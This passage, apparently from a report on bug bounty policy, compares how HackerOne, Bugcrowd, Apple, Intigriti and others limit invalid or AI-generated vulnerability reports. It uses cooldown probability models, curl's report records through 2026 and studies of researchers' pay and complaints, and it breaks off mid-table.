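| HackerOne's pause | Sending the last of three trial reports | Up to 90 days | Any report that passes triage | Programmes whose Signal requirement the person doesn't meet | Yes, every year |
| Bugcrowd's suspension | Ten invalid reports in a row, then a review of the account | 30 days | None announced | The account | Yes |
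| Bugcrowd's weekly cap | Accuracy below 50% over 90 days | At least 7 days, at six reports a week | None in the first 7 days | Managed bounties | Yes |
| Apple's pause | Repeated ineligible reports | 180 days | None, but Apple still processes reports with certain kinds of proof | Apple's bounty | Apple Account only |
| Apple's cap | An undisclosed number of open reports | Reportedly 30 days | Extra capacity on request | Apple's bounty | Apple Account only |

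### Three trial reports at HackerOne

Each programme on HackerOne can set a minimum Signal between −1.0 and 7.0. The usual setting is 0.0, which restricts people whose record over the past year is negative on balance. Few active researchers score above 3.0, so a programme that sets its minimum there relies on a small group of proven people.

Anyone below the minimum has three trial reports to share among all such programmes. A report that passes triage restores all three, whichever programme received it. This includes a vulnerability disclosure programme (VDP), which accepts reports of flaws but needn't pay for them. A duplicate restores one if the earlier report was valid and not yet public. A report restores none if HackerOne closes it as spam, not applicable or informative, or if the person withdraws it. The rule therefore gives people no extra reason to retract a mistake before a reviewer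 spends time on it.

The pause starts with the third report, before any verdict, so a fast submitter can't send dozens more while waiting. A programme can also ask HackerOne to limit each person to one or two open trial reports at a time. Some programmes accept no trial reports. In February, Node.js stopped taking HackerOne reports from newcomers without a Signal, according to its *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026).

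This pause replaced a 30-day timer, probably in autumn 2026. HackerOne gives no date, but in July GitHub still told newcomers they had up to four initial submissions. In *Navigating the AI Wave*, HackerOne's head of operations, Lee (2026), lists new controls over submission thresholds among the changes made from October onwards. A copy of HackerOne's older documentation describes a limit of five reports every 30 days. Under that limit, someone whose reports all failed could send about 60 a year, compared with about 12 now. HackerOne explains that the old timer treated everyone alike, whereas people who find real flaws now get their trial reports back at once.

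### Suspensions at Bugcrowd and Apple

Bugcrowd reviews an account after ten invalid reports in a row, and may suspend it for 30 days if its owner submitted automated or AI-generated findings without checking them properly. A careful researcher with a run of bad luck should therefore avoid suspension, if the reviewers can tell bad luck from carelessness. Bugcrowd permanently bans accounts it catches submission farming, such as those of firms that collect verdicts as training data.

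It isn't entirely clear how strict Bugcrowd now is. When it announced further changes in May, it listed bans on accounts that submit ten or more invalid reports but didn't mention a review or a 30-day period. It referred readers to the March rules for details, so the list may be a loose summary.

Apple's guidelines confirm the 180-day pause and add that Apple may permanently remove a researcher after more than two pauses. They don't give the number of bad reports that triggers a pause. Besides unchecked AI findings, the rule covers other ineligible reports, including those that lack a reliable way to reproduce the flaw and those about another company's product.

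Apple stops processing a paused researcher's reports and gives them no bounties or public credit. It still processes reports that include proof that is hard to fake, either a Target Flag or a demonstration in a fully packaged virtual copy of iOS or macOS. A Target Flag is a piece of data that a researcher can capture only by getting past a protection. This lets Apple learn about a serious flaw without reopening its queue to everything else the researcher might send. But the researcher apparently still goes unpaid, and so has a reason to wait until the pause ends to report the flaw.

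Apple introduced a cap on open reports in June 2026, but its guidelines from that month don't mention it. Ticong reports that people who reach the cap face a 30-day wait, and that researchers can ask for more capacity for urgent findings.

### How many failures to allow

Shutting out a few people can remove many bad reports if those people send most of them. When HackerOne introduced its thresholds, 10% of researchers were responsible for half of the reports that programmes closed as spam or not applicable, according to HackerOne's *Improving Public Bug Bounty Programs with Signal Requirements*. But it is difficult to recognise those people from a handful of verdicts.

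If a share v of a person's reports are valid and each verdict is independent of the others, the chance that their next n reports are all invalid is (1 − v)ⁿ.

| Failures in a row | 3% of reports valid | 25% valid | 60% valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 75% | 40% |
| 3 | 91% | 42% | 6% |
| 5 | 86% | 24% | 1% |
| 10 | 74% | 6% | 0.01% |

A cooldown after one failure would catch nearly all the weak submitters, but also 40% of people whose reports are usually right. Waiting for three failures would still catch 91% of the weak submitters, but only 6% of the people who are usually right. Raising the limit beyond three mainly helps people in the middle column, whose risk of a cooldown falls from 42% to 6% if the rule allows ten failures.

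Programmes have good reason to care about those people, because many capable beginners probably start out with a validity rate of around 25%. That rate is not necessarily poor, since curl's was only somewhere above 15% before the surge of AI reports.

Allowing more strikes means reviewers have to read more bad reports. In a hypothetical group of 100 newcomers, 90 submit valid reports 3% of the time and 10 do so 25% of the time. Reviewers read each person's reports until one is valid or the person runs out of strikes.

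| | Three strikes | Ten strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Weak newcomers shut out | 82 of 90 | 66 of 90 |
| Promising newcomers shut out | 4 of 10 | Fewer than 1 of 10 |
| Reports reviewed | 285 | 825 |

Allowing ten strikes spares almost four promising newcomers, but reviewers have to read 540 more reports, of which about 19 would be valid. At an hour per report, that is about 150 hours for each newcomer spared. A large company might accept that workload, but volunteers with three hours a week couldn't.

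The number of strikes allowed also affects how many reports a weak submitter can send in a year. Someone with a 3% validity rate who sends a report every day the rules permit could send about 12 a year under HackerOne's rule and about 100 under Bugcrowd's. The Bugcrowd figure assumes that the platform suspends the account after every ten straight failures and then restarts the count. If the suspension lasted 90 days instead of 30, the figure would still be about 43.

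### Bad luck and prolific researchers

The chances in the first table apply to one particular run of reports. Someone who keeps submitting for years has many more opportunities to be unlucky. The average number of reports a person sends before failing n times in a row is:

((1 − v)⁻ⁿ − 1)/v

For a researcher with a 60% validity rate, this gives about 24 reports before three failures in a row. Someone sending two reports a week would therefore hit a three-strike rule roughly every three months. Ten failures in a row would take almost 16,000 reports. HackerOne avoids repeatedly pausing its best researchers only because a good Signal exempts them from its three-strike limit. A programme that copied the limit without the exemption would repeatedly pause its busiest researchers.

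Verdicts probably aren't independent. A researcher who misreads a programme's scope may make the same mistake in several reports before hearing back. Suppose a researcher's reports are valid 60% of the time on average, but good spells, when 90% are valid, alternate with equally long bad spells, when only 30% are. If a run falls within a single spell, the chance of three invalid reports in a row is 17%, compared with 6% if verdicts were independent. The chance of ten in a row rises from 0.01% to about 1.4%, an increase of more than a hundredfold.

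Reviewers' mistakes add to the risk. If reviewers confirm only 70% of real flaws, a researcher whose reports are 60% valid gets only 42% of them accepted, and the chance of three failures in a row rises to about 20%, even if the mistakes are independent. They may not be, because an AI agent that misunderstands one report could easily misunderstand the next one like it. Lee writes that AI agents now handle close to half of HackerOne's reports, closing clear spam, duplicates and other simple cases at least as accurately as human analysts. A researcher who comments on an automatic closure gets a human review, which should catch some of the agents' mistakes.

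### Early release and newcomers

Early release makes the length of a cooldown depend on how good the person's reports are. Suppose a newcomer to HackerOne uses up their three trial reports in one afternoon. They are paused immediately, but one valid report ends the pause. With a 60% validity rate, they have a 94% chance of at least one valid report and usually wait only as long as triage takes. The chance is 58% at a validity rate of 25%, and 9% at a rate of 3%.

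The other paused researchers can still send reports to vulnerability disclosure programmes (VDPs), and one valid report ends the pause. Getting one takes an average of four reports for someone with a 25% validity rate and 33 for someone with a 3% rate. This is a reasonable test of skill, but staff at programmes that pay no bounties have to review the reports.

Whether a weak submitter would try to earn early release depends on what a failed report costs. At the earlier example's $20 per failure, Ben, with his 3% validity rate, would spend about $650 on failed reports to a VDP before getting a valid one. The trial reports he would regain are worth only about $34 to him, so he would rather wait. If AI cuts the cost of a failed report to $1, he would spend about $32 to regain trial reports worth about $93. Early release could then move invalid reports from paid programmes to unpaid ones. HackerOne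 could limit this by capping the number of VDP reports a paused person may send, though that would also slow down a skilled newcomer.

How a platform treats duplicates matters a good deal to skilled newcomers. Suppose 35% of a researcher's valid reports are duplicates and the validity rate is again 60%. If duplicates counted as failures, the chance of using up all three trial reports without a fresh valid finding would be 23%. Because HackerOne gives back one report for each eligible duplicate, the chance is about 13%.

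Bugcrowd limits new accounts to one report awaiting review at a time and six reports a week. These limits last at least a week and end once the account's accuracy is above 50%. A newcomer therefore can't send fifty bad reports before anyone reviews the first, but can keep submitting after several honest mistakes.

Bugcrowd applies the weekly cap to established accounts whose accuracy drops below 50%, which it starts to check after ten submissions in 90 days. This test catches many researchers with decent accuracy. With ten independent verdicts, a researcher whose true rate is 60% has about a 17% chance of falling below 50%, and someone at 25% has a 92% chance. But the penalty is mild, because most careful researchers would send fewer than the six reports a week it allows. It would have limited Bynario during its run of macOS findings. Bugcrowd exempts accounts with a proven record, which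 would help an established team but not a new one.

### Caps that follow the record

Intigriti, a European platform, relies on how many reports a person has open. The limits in Intigriti's *Submission limits (open submissions)* depend on the person's last 20 reports:

| Share of reports valid | Reports allowed open at once |
|---|---|
| Five or fewer reports processed so far | 2 |
| Below 20% | 2 |
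| 20–40% | 3 |
| 40–60% | 5 |
| 60–80% | 7 |
| 80% or more | No limit |

These rules set no fixed waiting period, and a single rejection changes little. A newcomer gets the same allowance as someone with a very poor record, but can move up to a larger one after six reports.

A cap on open reports loosens as reviewers get faster. If Intigriti closes each report after four days, a person limited to two open reports can send about 180 a year. If closing takes 30 days, the same person can send only about 24. The cap therefore reduces the load most when reviewers are overwhelmed, but that is also when it delays good newcomers most. A fixed-length cooldown doesn't change with review speed.

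Cantina, which also serves cryptocurrency projects, ties its cap to experience, as Immunefi does with its daily limit for newcomers. According to Rao's *Why can't I submit more findings / I hit a submission rate limit*, Cantina limits newer accounts across the platform and relaxes the limit as they build a reputation. Support staff can't lift it, even for an urgent finding. The vulnerability database VulDB has something closer to a cooldown. Its *Blacklisting* lists restrictions lasting days or weeks for people who submit many weak entries, including duplicates as well as rejected ones.

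### Deposits with different refunds

The refund rules mostly determine whether a deposit deters weak submitters without punishing honest ones. Code4rena keeps its $25 deposit whenever a report is invalid. Cantina's *Deposits for Bounty Submissions* is more lenient. Researchers lose the deposit for spam, careless AI-generated reports or heavily exaggerated severity, but not for honest mistakes. Each bounty's owner sets the amount, and Cantina gives $100 as an example.

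Under Cantina's version, reviewers must judge why a report failed as well as whether it did, but they don't have to be very good at it. Ben expects to gain $10.60 from each report before any deposit, so a $100 deposit would make his reports unprofitable if reviewers classed more than about 11% of his rejected ones as spam. Ana would lose little even if reviewers occasionally classed her rejected reports as spam, because far fewer of her reports fail.

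HackenProof, another cryptocurrency platform, relies less on judgement. Under its *Report Submission Requirements*, some programmes charge a fee, which they refund if the report earns a bounty or duplicates a valid one. Researchers in its top 100 can ask for credit if they have an urgent report and no money in their account. Ethereum, the blockchain project, requires everyone who submits a report to destroy a small amount of its currency, and nobody gets a refund. This rule is simple to run and doesn't require a verdict on the report, but researchers pay the same amount per report whether or not the flaw is real.

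### Higher pay for proven researchers

GitHub combines its Signal requirement with better pay for people who have already found vulnerabilities. In July 2026 it announced a permanent invitation-only tier. Researchers qualify with one critical finding, two high-severity findings, four medium ones or seven low ones.

| Severity | Public programme | Invitation-only tier |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
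| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

The entry criteria count only successes, so on their own they wouldn't discourage anyone from sending reports in bulk. A person with a 3% validity rate could expect to have seven low-severity findings after about 233 reports. HackerOne's limit of 12 trial reports a year makes that impractical, because sending that many would take almost 20 years.

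Failures do count towards Signal. In an earlier post, GitHub warned that it would close reports in its published ineligible categories as not applicable, which might lower the sender's score. A researcher who misjudges GitHub's scope a few times could therefore be limited to trial reports at other companies' programmes too. The tier gives good researchers a reason to stay despite that risk.

### New accounts

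None of these limits works unless the platform checks identities. Otherwise, Ben can send three reports, open another account and send three more without waiting 90 days.

Bugcrowd found that many low-quality reports came from new or rotating accounts, and that people used several accounts to get round its penalties or spread their reports. Its *Platform Behavior Standards* already impose another ban on anyone who opens a new account after a permanent ban, with a possible review after a year. Immunefi bans every account connected with a person who uses several to evade its limits. But a platform can't enforce these rules unless it can tell that two accounts belong to the same person.

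Bugcrowd therefore made identity checks compulsory for its managed bounties in May 2026. Bugcrowd's *Verifying Your Identity* explains that the researcher photographs an official document and takes a live webcam picture, and that an outside company, Jumio, compares the two. If the document already belongs to another Bugcrowd account, including a banned one, the system rejects it automatically. Bugcrowd doesn't state whether the system would also catch a banned person who used a different document. People with more than one nationality may hold several documents, and Bugcrowd encourages them to verify each one.

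HackerOne followed between July and September, according to Lee. HackerOne's *ID Verification* allows one verified profile per person and requires yearly renewal. Anyone who gets somebody else to complete the check risks a permanent ban. Renewal makes buying a verified account riskier, because the original owner has to appear on camera again.

These checks should stop most people who open new accounts casually. They are less likely to stop a firm that collects verdicts to train its AI system, because it can ask 20 employees to each verify an account honestly, and each account would have its own trial reports. Bugcrowd would have to spot the connection between the accounts from their reports, as it did in March.

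Both platforms let people without a verified identity report to vulnerability disclosure programmes (VDPs), which pay nothing. This allows anonymous reports but gives VDPs less protection against junk than paid programmes have. Bugcrowd does require everyone, including people who report to VDPs, to pass a test that a human is using the browser.

### Whom the identity checks exclude

HackerOne requires researchers to be at least 18 and to own a physical document that its partner, Veriff, supports. Younger people can ask about other ways to verify themselves. HackerOne makes no exceptions for people whose documents Veriff doesn't support, and it doesn't check documents by hand. The company that owns a programme can't waive the requirement, even for a researcher whose work it knows.

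The check may also be awkward for security researchers, who are more likely than most people to use a VPN (which hides the user's location), a browser extension that blocks scripts, or a phone with its built-in restrictions removed. Researchers can't use any of these during the session. They can switch to an ordinary device for five minutes, but someone who needs to hide from a government may not want to give a company a passport photograph.

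The identity check probably excludes few researchers who could previously be paid, because platforms already had to verify identities before paying bounties, as Cyber Security News' *HackerOne Requires ID Verification for Bug Bounty Program Submissions* points out. But someone who couldn't pass a check could still report a flaw and forgo the bounty. Now they can do that only through a VDP or outside the platform, so a company that runs only a paid programme may never receive the report unless it also publishes another way to reach its security team.

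## Programme records: report volume and validity before and after rule changes

Most of the platforms' new rules date from 2026, so there are few records yet of what followed. Of the programmes below, only Bugcrowd introduced a true cooldown, and it did so alongside several other rules. The fullest records come from curl, which never used a cooldown but tried almost every other measure. By May 2026, curl was receiving security reports four to five times as often as in 2024, according to *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026). The share of its reports that were valid had also tripled in a few months, for reasons that had little to do with who was allowed to submit. Other programmes' before-and-after figures are therefore hard to interpret.

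### What curl tried while it still paid

curl began its bounty in April 2019. Six years later Stenberg, posting as bagder, counted 520 reports. The team had confirmed 78 of them (15%) as vulnerabilities, and another 104 (20%) described bugs that weren't security flaws. Stenberg had marked only 11 as "AI slop", his term for worthless AI-written reports.

The validity rate fell in 2025. Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] May 9, 2025*, one of his weekly emails, lists 32 reports for the year so far, with two confirmed vulnerabilities and six pieces of AI slop. The rate stayed low, and Stenberg later put it below 5% from the start of 2025. The May figures alone could have been bad luck, since a 15% validity rate would produce two or fewer confirmed vulnerabilities in 32 reports about 12% of the time.

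Obvious AI slop explains only part of the drop. Without the six slop reports, the rate in early May would have been two in 26, or about 8%, which is only half the earlier rate. Stenberg suspected that AI had misled many other reporters in ways harder to spot. He also suggested that researchers might have found most of the easy flaws in the bounty's first five years, which would have lowered the rate even without AI. The many real flaws found in 2026 suggest that plenty were left, at least for people with newer tools.

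curl's first response was to ask reporters about AI. From May 2025, anyone who had used an AI tool to find a problem had to disclose it, as The New Stack reported, and could expect a stream of follow-up questions to check that a human understood the report. curl also immediately banned people who sent AI slop and ridiculed them in public. Stenberg's list of examples had 21 entries by July. But ridicule has little effect on people who use pseudonyms, and many of curl's reporters do, according to Stenberg, in *Do excellent vulnerability reports*.

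The bans failed partly because banned people could open new accounts. Stenberg also complained in *Death by a thousand slops* that for every reporter who went away there seemed to be a thousand more. Most reports to projects like curl come from people who have never reported to the project before. A ban or cooldown at a single project can't stop a person's first report, so it achieves very little if most bad reporters send only one.

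A permanent ban is stricter than any cooldown, and curl's bans failed, which suggests that a cooldown covering only one project may not work either. Barring people from a whole platform might work better if the same people were sending one report to each of many projects. Since curl's bans failed, HackerOne has also made it harder to open a second account, but its identity checks don't cover programmes that pay nothing, which now include curl's.

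Stenberg wanted to block people with poor reputations from submitting reports, but wrote in August 2025 that HackerOne had no setting for this. HackerOne's Signal thresholds, which Node.js adopted a few months later, come close, although they normally let people below the threshold submit some trial reports.

By December, curl was receiving twelve HackerOne reports in a week without confirming any of them, according to Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] December 20, 2025*, although some good reports arrived by email. According to figures HackerOne gave curl, its report volume had risen sharply over the previous four quarters, while volume at other open-source programmes that paid bounties, including Ruby, Rails and Node.js, had stayed mostly flat or fallen slightly. Stenberg thought the money was a large part of the explanation, but money alone can't explain why curl had a much bigger problem than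 other programmes that also paid.

### What happened when the money stopped

curl stopped paying at the end of January 2026, after spending more than $100,000 on 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. It left HackerOne at the same time and asked people to report flaws through GitHub. Reports became less frequent, but Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026* cautioned that the change of platform might have caused a temporary lull. Some AI slop had already reached the new inbox.

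Stenberg (2026) explained in *curl security moves again* that GitHub lacked features curl wanted, such as a way to publish invalid reports. In March curl returned to HackerOne, still without paying for reports. Stenberg wondered whether this would again let in reports from people who hadn't worked out where to send them.

Volume did rise again. By mid-April a new report was arriving every 20 hours on average, according to Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026*, which was a little over double the rate in 2025. So the lack of a reward wasn't enough to keep volume down. But the reports were much better than before. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, put the share of confirmed vulnerabilities at 15–16%, and more of the remaining reports described real bugs. These figures give the following rough weekly averages:

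| | 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | About 4 | About 8.4 |
| Share confirmed as vulnerabilities | Under 5% | 15–16% |
| Confirmed vulnerabilities | Under 0.2 | About 1.3 |
| Other reports | About 4 | About 7 |

Confirmed vulnerabilities rose at least sixfold and the validity rate tripled, but the number of other reports also rose by more than three-quarters. Anyone who looked only at the validity rate would have wrongly concluded that the workload problem was going away.

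When a Mastodon user asked what curl had changed in March to improve the reports, Stenberg, posting as bagder (2026), replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". More than twenty other open-source projects told him in an informal poll that they had seen the same trend.

The validity rate of reports to curl tripled within two months of its return to HackerOne. If curl had introduced a thirty-day cooldown on the day it returned, the cooldown would have looked like a great success. Bugcrowd introduced its suspensions in the month curl returned, so any improvement in Bugcrowd's figures since then would also be weak evidence that the suspensions worked.

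Better tools may not fully explain curl's improvement, because curl had also stopped paying for reports a month earlier. By October, AI slop had been practically gone from curl since the spring, according to *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026). That month, Google stopped accepting some reports in a programme that did pay, because most of the automated ones were invalid. If better tools had been enough to eliminate bad reports, Google should have benefited too. But Microsoft also pays for reports, and the share of its reports with nothing to fix fell while the total rose tenfold. Payment probably attracts some bad reports, but these cases can't show how many.

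Report volume at curl kept rising after the payments ended. The software company Pinggy cites this to argue that much of the slop sent to curl never had a financial motive. But most of the reports behind the rise were no longer slop, so the rise is weak evidence about why people had sent slop earlier.

### A month closed to everyone

curl stopped accepting vulnerability reports altogether from 1 July to 3 August 2026, except from customers with paid support contracts. The team needed a rest. The closure applied to good and bad reporters alike and wasn't a penalty for rejected reports, so it couldn't deter anyone from sending a weak one. But it did incapacitate almost everyone for a month, which makes it a rough test of whether people save up their reports while they are barred.

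At April's pace, about 40 reports would have arrived during the closure. Stenberg feared a surge of reports when submissions reopened, and the first arrived within 30 minutes. But only seven came in the first week, one of which described a real vulnerability, according to the August emails that begin with Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] August 1, 2026*. The second week was also quiet, though it included one old-fashioned AI slop report, whose sender curl banned.

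Most of the missing reports therefore didn't arrive as soon as the programme reopened. Summer holidays could explain some of the shortfall, but Stenberg, who also belongs to other projects' security teams, had seen no real slowdown there in July (Stenberg, 2026, *What the bliss taught us*). Some people may have used their AI tools on other projects instead, while others may have lost interest or assumed that somebody else would report the same flaw.

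This is mild support for using cooldowns to reduce workload. In the earlier example, Ben could defeat a bar by saving up his bad reports and sending them all when he returned. If most people don't do this, a cooldown removes more work than that example suggests. But people may not save up reports of real flaws either, and then a cooldown loses those reports instead of delaying them.

It is hard to tell from the later figures how many real flaws went unreported in July. curl fixed nine vulnerabilities in its early September release and published 24 with its October release, according to Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] October 16, 2026*. Some of these might have been reported sooner if the programme had stayed open, but new tools could also have found them for the first time in the autumn.

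### Programmes with less complete records

The other programmes published far fewer figures than curl. The table shows what each one did and where people could go instead.

| Programme | Change in 2026 | Cooldown? | Other outlets for reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node.js | Minimum Signal of 1.0, then no newcomers | No, apart from HackerOne's limit on trial reports | Direct messages to the security team on Slack |
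| Bugcrowd | Suspensions, bans and identity checks | Yes | Other platforms |
| Internet Bug Bounty | Payouts paused | No | The affected projects, without payment |
| Google's open-source programme | No more reports of product flaws | No | Other Google programmes |

Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript programs, received over 30 reports between 15 December and 15 January. It said this was more than its team could handle but gave no figure for an earlier month, so the size of the increase is unclear. Node.js also wrote that low-quality reports had been increasing for years, whereas HackerOne's comparison showed no meaningful rise in its total volume. Both can be true if bad reports had been replacing good ones.

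The surge began before curl stopped paying, so people leaving curl can't have started it, though they might have added to it later. Node.js at first let newcomers send a limited number of reports, but closed its HackerOne programme to them on 19 February, less than three weeks after curl's bounty ended. It didn't explain why. Perhaps even a few reports from each newcomer were too many, which is a risk for any rule that acts only after somebody has sent a bad report.

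Node.js gave no figures for volume or validity after either change. A fall in HackerOne reports alone wouldn't show that the rules had worked, because newcomers who would previously have sent a formal report now have to contact the security team on Slack. The team would need to count those messages too.

Bugcrowd's 334% figure describes growth in the queue of reports waiting for review, which can grow much faster than submissions. Suppose 100 reports normally arrive each day, reviewers can handle 100 a day, and 300 are waiting. If arrivals rise to 148 a day, the queue grows by 48 a day and reaches about 1,300 after three weeks. A 48% rise in submissions has then increased the queue by more than 330%.

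In this example, a rule that cut submissions by a third would stop the queue from growing, and a slightly stronger one would gradually clear it. Hiring reviewers or closing simple cases automatically could have the same effect, so the length of the queue can't show whether a cooldown deterred anyone.

Bugcrowd introduced its suspensions together with permanent bans, identity checks and rules against squatting on newly launched programmes. It later listed measures that "seem to make a dent", including identity checks, reputation and limits on new researchers, but gave no supporting numbers. Even if Bugcrowd published figures showing a fall in bad reports, the effect of the suspensions would be hard to separate from that of the other rules.

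The Internet Bug Bounty, a shared programme that pays for reports of flaws in open-source software, funded curl's rewards for years but had paused payouts by 11 April. Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026* suggests that a growing volume of fairly good reports contributed to the pause. If so, a cooldown would have been the wrong remedy, because more valid reports can exhaust a limited budget sooner. The pause removed a source of payment for researchers but did not necessarily stop them from reporting flaws to the projects.

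On 1 October, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source programme, which covers software such as the programming language Go. Markovic reported that Google blamed a significant rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". Google gave no counts. A cooldown might have helped, since bad reports caused the overload, but Google closed this part of the programme to everyone, whatever their record.

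Google also asked researchers to send some reports to its other bounty programmes, including its cloud programme for some products, or to its Patch Rewards Program, which pays for security improvements to its open-source projects. Patch Rewards leaves more of the work to researchers. Google has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027. A useful update would count reports across all these programmes, because a fall in one could be due to reports moving to another.

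HackerOne's totals avoid part of this problem because they cover many programmes at once. Submissions to the platform rose by 76% in a year, and about a quarter were still valid. If the share stayed at exactly a quarter, every 100 reports (25 valid and 75 invalid) became 176 (44 valid and 132 invalid). A cooldown that then removed half of the invalid reports and no valid ones would still leave 110 reports, 10 more than before the rise, and reviewers would have 19 more real flaws to deal with.

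### When the reports are true

In October 2026, curl received about ten new reports a day for several days, according to Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. People had used AI for all of the hundreds of reports curl had received in the previous few months. The reports were typically accurate but much too wordy, and often included a good reproducer. However, both AI tools and the people using them were still bad at telling a security flaw from an ordinary bug.

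A valid report takes more work than an obviously false one. Stenberg has to verify the claim, judge how serious it is, work out which versions have the flaw and write a fix, since reports rarely include one. He then writes a public advisory and discusses it all with the reporter and the rest of the team. This takes hours to days per report, according to the slides for his talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026).

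The slides also quote an example from the security company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them all at half an hour each would cost $128,000 in staff time before any fixes, or about $36 per finding, compared with 9 cents to produce each one.

A cooldown triggered by rejection can't solve the problem of too many valid reports, because valid reports aren't rejected. Between 16 and 24 October, the number of confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for curl's next release rose from five to thirteen. Even if a cooldown had stopped all other reports during that time, the team would have had eight days of work to do in just over a week, assuming one working day per vulnerability. That would occupy one person full time, and most of the team don't work on curl full time.

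A cooldown could increase this part of the load. If fear of rejection leads Ana to check her doubtful findings, she may send better evidence for the real ones and discover that some are more serious than she thought. That would help curl's users, but it would save the team only the time it used to spend on her mistakes. And if she spends a cooldown looking for more flaws, she may return with several valid reports at once.

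Ignoring minor flaws can also lead to disputes. Each publicly recognised vulnerability gets a CVE, a standard identifier that other organisations use to track it. curl can assign its own CVEs, but a reporter whose finding it rejects can appeal. One person appealed in February over a bug that curl had fixed in December. MITRE, which handled the appeal, asked curl three times to explain its decision before agreeing with it in June. A cooldown would give people another reason to dispute a rejection, and each dispute takes time.

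Cooldowns also risk penalising people who report real bugs. In November, Anthropic sent curl 45 findings from its OSS Scanner, a service that looks for vulnerabilities in open-source software. curl had confirmed five as vulnerabilities by the time of Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] November 14, 2026* and considered almost all the others ordinary bugs. If a newcomer had sent these findings one at a time in random order, there would have been a 70% chance that none of the first three was a vulnerability and a 27% chance that none of the first ten was.

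A three-strikes rule would therefore probably have shut this newcomer out, even though nearly all the findings pointed to something worth fixing. The same scanner had already helped an Anthropic researcher find one of curl's worst flaws in a long time. The flaw, which the researcher reported in September, could let a malicious server run code on a user's computer. A platform could reduce the risk of excluding useful reporters by not counting reports of genuine bugs as failures. HackerOne counts them as failures when a programme closes them as informative.

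curl's newest policy creates an even stranger case. Since 26 October it has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity publicly on GitHub, and it closes such reports as informative if they arrive on HackerOne, according to Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*. A newcomer could thus report a real vulnerability and still get a verdict that other programmes treat as a failure. If curl set a Signal requirement, the report would use up one of the newcomer's three trial reports.

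The policy is meant to share the work among more people, although Stenberg acknowledges that each report takes as much work as before. Public discussion also gives attackers slightly more time to exploit a flaw before users receive the fix. curl accepts that risk only for less serious flaws, which make up more than 90% of its submissions.

There are some signs that more people are helping. Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] November 21, 2026* describes volunteers who pick up publicly reported bugs and propose fixes, often using AI. But Stenberg has to review what they send, which adds to his work. After a steep rise in AI-assisted code changes, curl limited each contributor to two open proposals. Like Apple's cap, the limit also slows down people whose work is good.

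curl received eight vulnerability reports in the week of that email and confirmed none of them, but the lull didn't last. In early December, Anthropic's scanner produced another 25 findings, all of low severity, and curl postponed them until after its next release. It already had 19 vulnerabilities to publish with that release, according to Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] December 5, 2026*. Stenberg now finds the reports harder to count because most of them arrive on GitHub, so curl's future figures won't be directly comparable with its earlier ones.

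## Evidence on skilled researchers: surveys, pay studies and individual cases

Programme records don't show which researchers a rule change drives away, or why. Surveys and pay studies offer better evidence, although none of those below examined a cooldown. They suggest that slow replies and disputed verdicts bother researchers most, and that some of the best work depends far more on pay than ordinary reports do.

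### What researchers complain about

For *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty* (2023), Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues asked 56 bug bounty researchers in 2019 to list what they liked and disliked about the work. They then had 159 people rate the 54 factors drawn from those lists, and interviewed 24 people for about 43 minutes each.

From the ratings they calculated a score π for each factor. The chance that a participant rates factor j above factor k is then:

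π(j) / (π(j) + π(k))

Slow or missing replies scored highest among the challenges, at 0.130. Dissatisfaction with a programme's response, such as a downgraded severity, came next at 0.120, followed by unclear scope (0.082), poor support from the platform (0.079) and duplicates (0.078). By the formula, a researcher has about a 63% chance of considering slow replies a bigger problem than duplicates.

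A cooldown would worsen the second complaint, about how programmes evaluate reports. Sixteen of the 24 interviewees recalled disagreeing with a programme's evaluation of a flaw, and eight said that programme managers had misunderstood reports. With a cooldown, researchers who lost such a dispute would lose the bounty and also be temporarily unable to submit reports, and an appeal might come too late to help. One interviewee who had asked a platform to mediate could request an update only every two weeks, so a thirty-day cooldown would be almost over by the second request.

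Two interviewees said they might not report a potential flaw, to avoid an argument over scope. A cooldown would give such researchers another reason to hold back. A third interviewee said that exploiting flaws becomes more attractive when a programme is frustrating. These are only three people, and each interview covered only some of the factors, so the counts don't show how common such views are.

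Money was the most important benefit, scoring 0.191, followed by learning at 0.170. Reputation scored only 0.048, so a researcher has about an 80% chance of rating money above reputation. A rule that only lowers a researcher's reputation may therefore deter less than one that stops them from earning. But reputation also brings invitations to private programmes, and nine interviewees said that programmes don't take researchers seriously without it.

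The survey reached people who were still active, which seriously limits its use for judging cooldowns. The first questionnaire asked separately why people leave programmes, but Akgul and colleagues merged those answers with the general challenges because they overlapped so much. The ranking therefore shows what annoys researchers who stayed, and those who quit may have had other reasons. About a third of those who gave a figure had found at least 100 bugs, but the scores combine their answers with those of beginners. The answers also date from before the surge in AI reports, when replies were probably faster.

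### Pay and the best reports

A cooldown reduces what researchers can expect to earn, so studies of pay give some idea of how many it might drive away. In *Hacking for good*, Sridhar and Ng (2021) analysed more than 50,000 valid reports that HackerOne programmes received between August 2014 and January 2020. They estimated an elasticity of supply between 0.1 and 0.2, meaning that 10% higher bounties bring only 1–2% more valid reports. The median programme received four valid reports a month, and they estimated that doubling its bounties would add about half a report.

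Sridhar and Ng think their estimate of the effect of pay is probably too low, because they had no data on severity. A month with two severe flaws has high average payments but few reports, which makes pay look less effective than it is. HackerOne's programme managers also told them that newcomers care least about the size of a bounty and that the best researchers, who have plenty of other opportunities, care more. Sridhar and Ng couldn't test this with their data.

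*Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* offers a better test. In July 2024 Google raised the top reward in its main programme from $31,337 to $101,010, while rewards for its least important products barely changed. The study compares the 18 months before the increase with the six months after, covering 957 distinct flaws from 487 researchers. Google's reviewers label reports of exceptional quality "high merit".

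| Type of flaw | Found per month before | Found per month after | Rise in average payment | Elasticity (95% confidence interval) |
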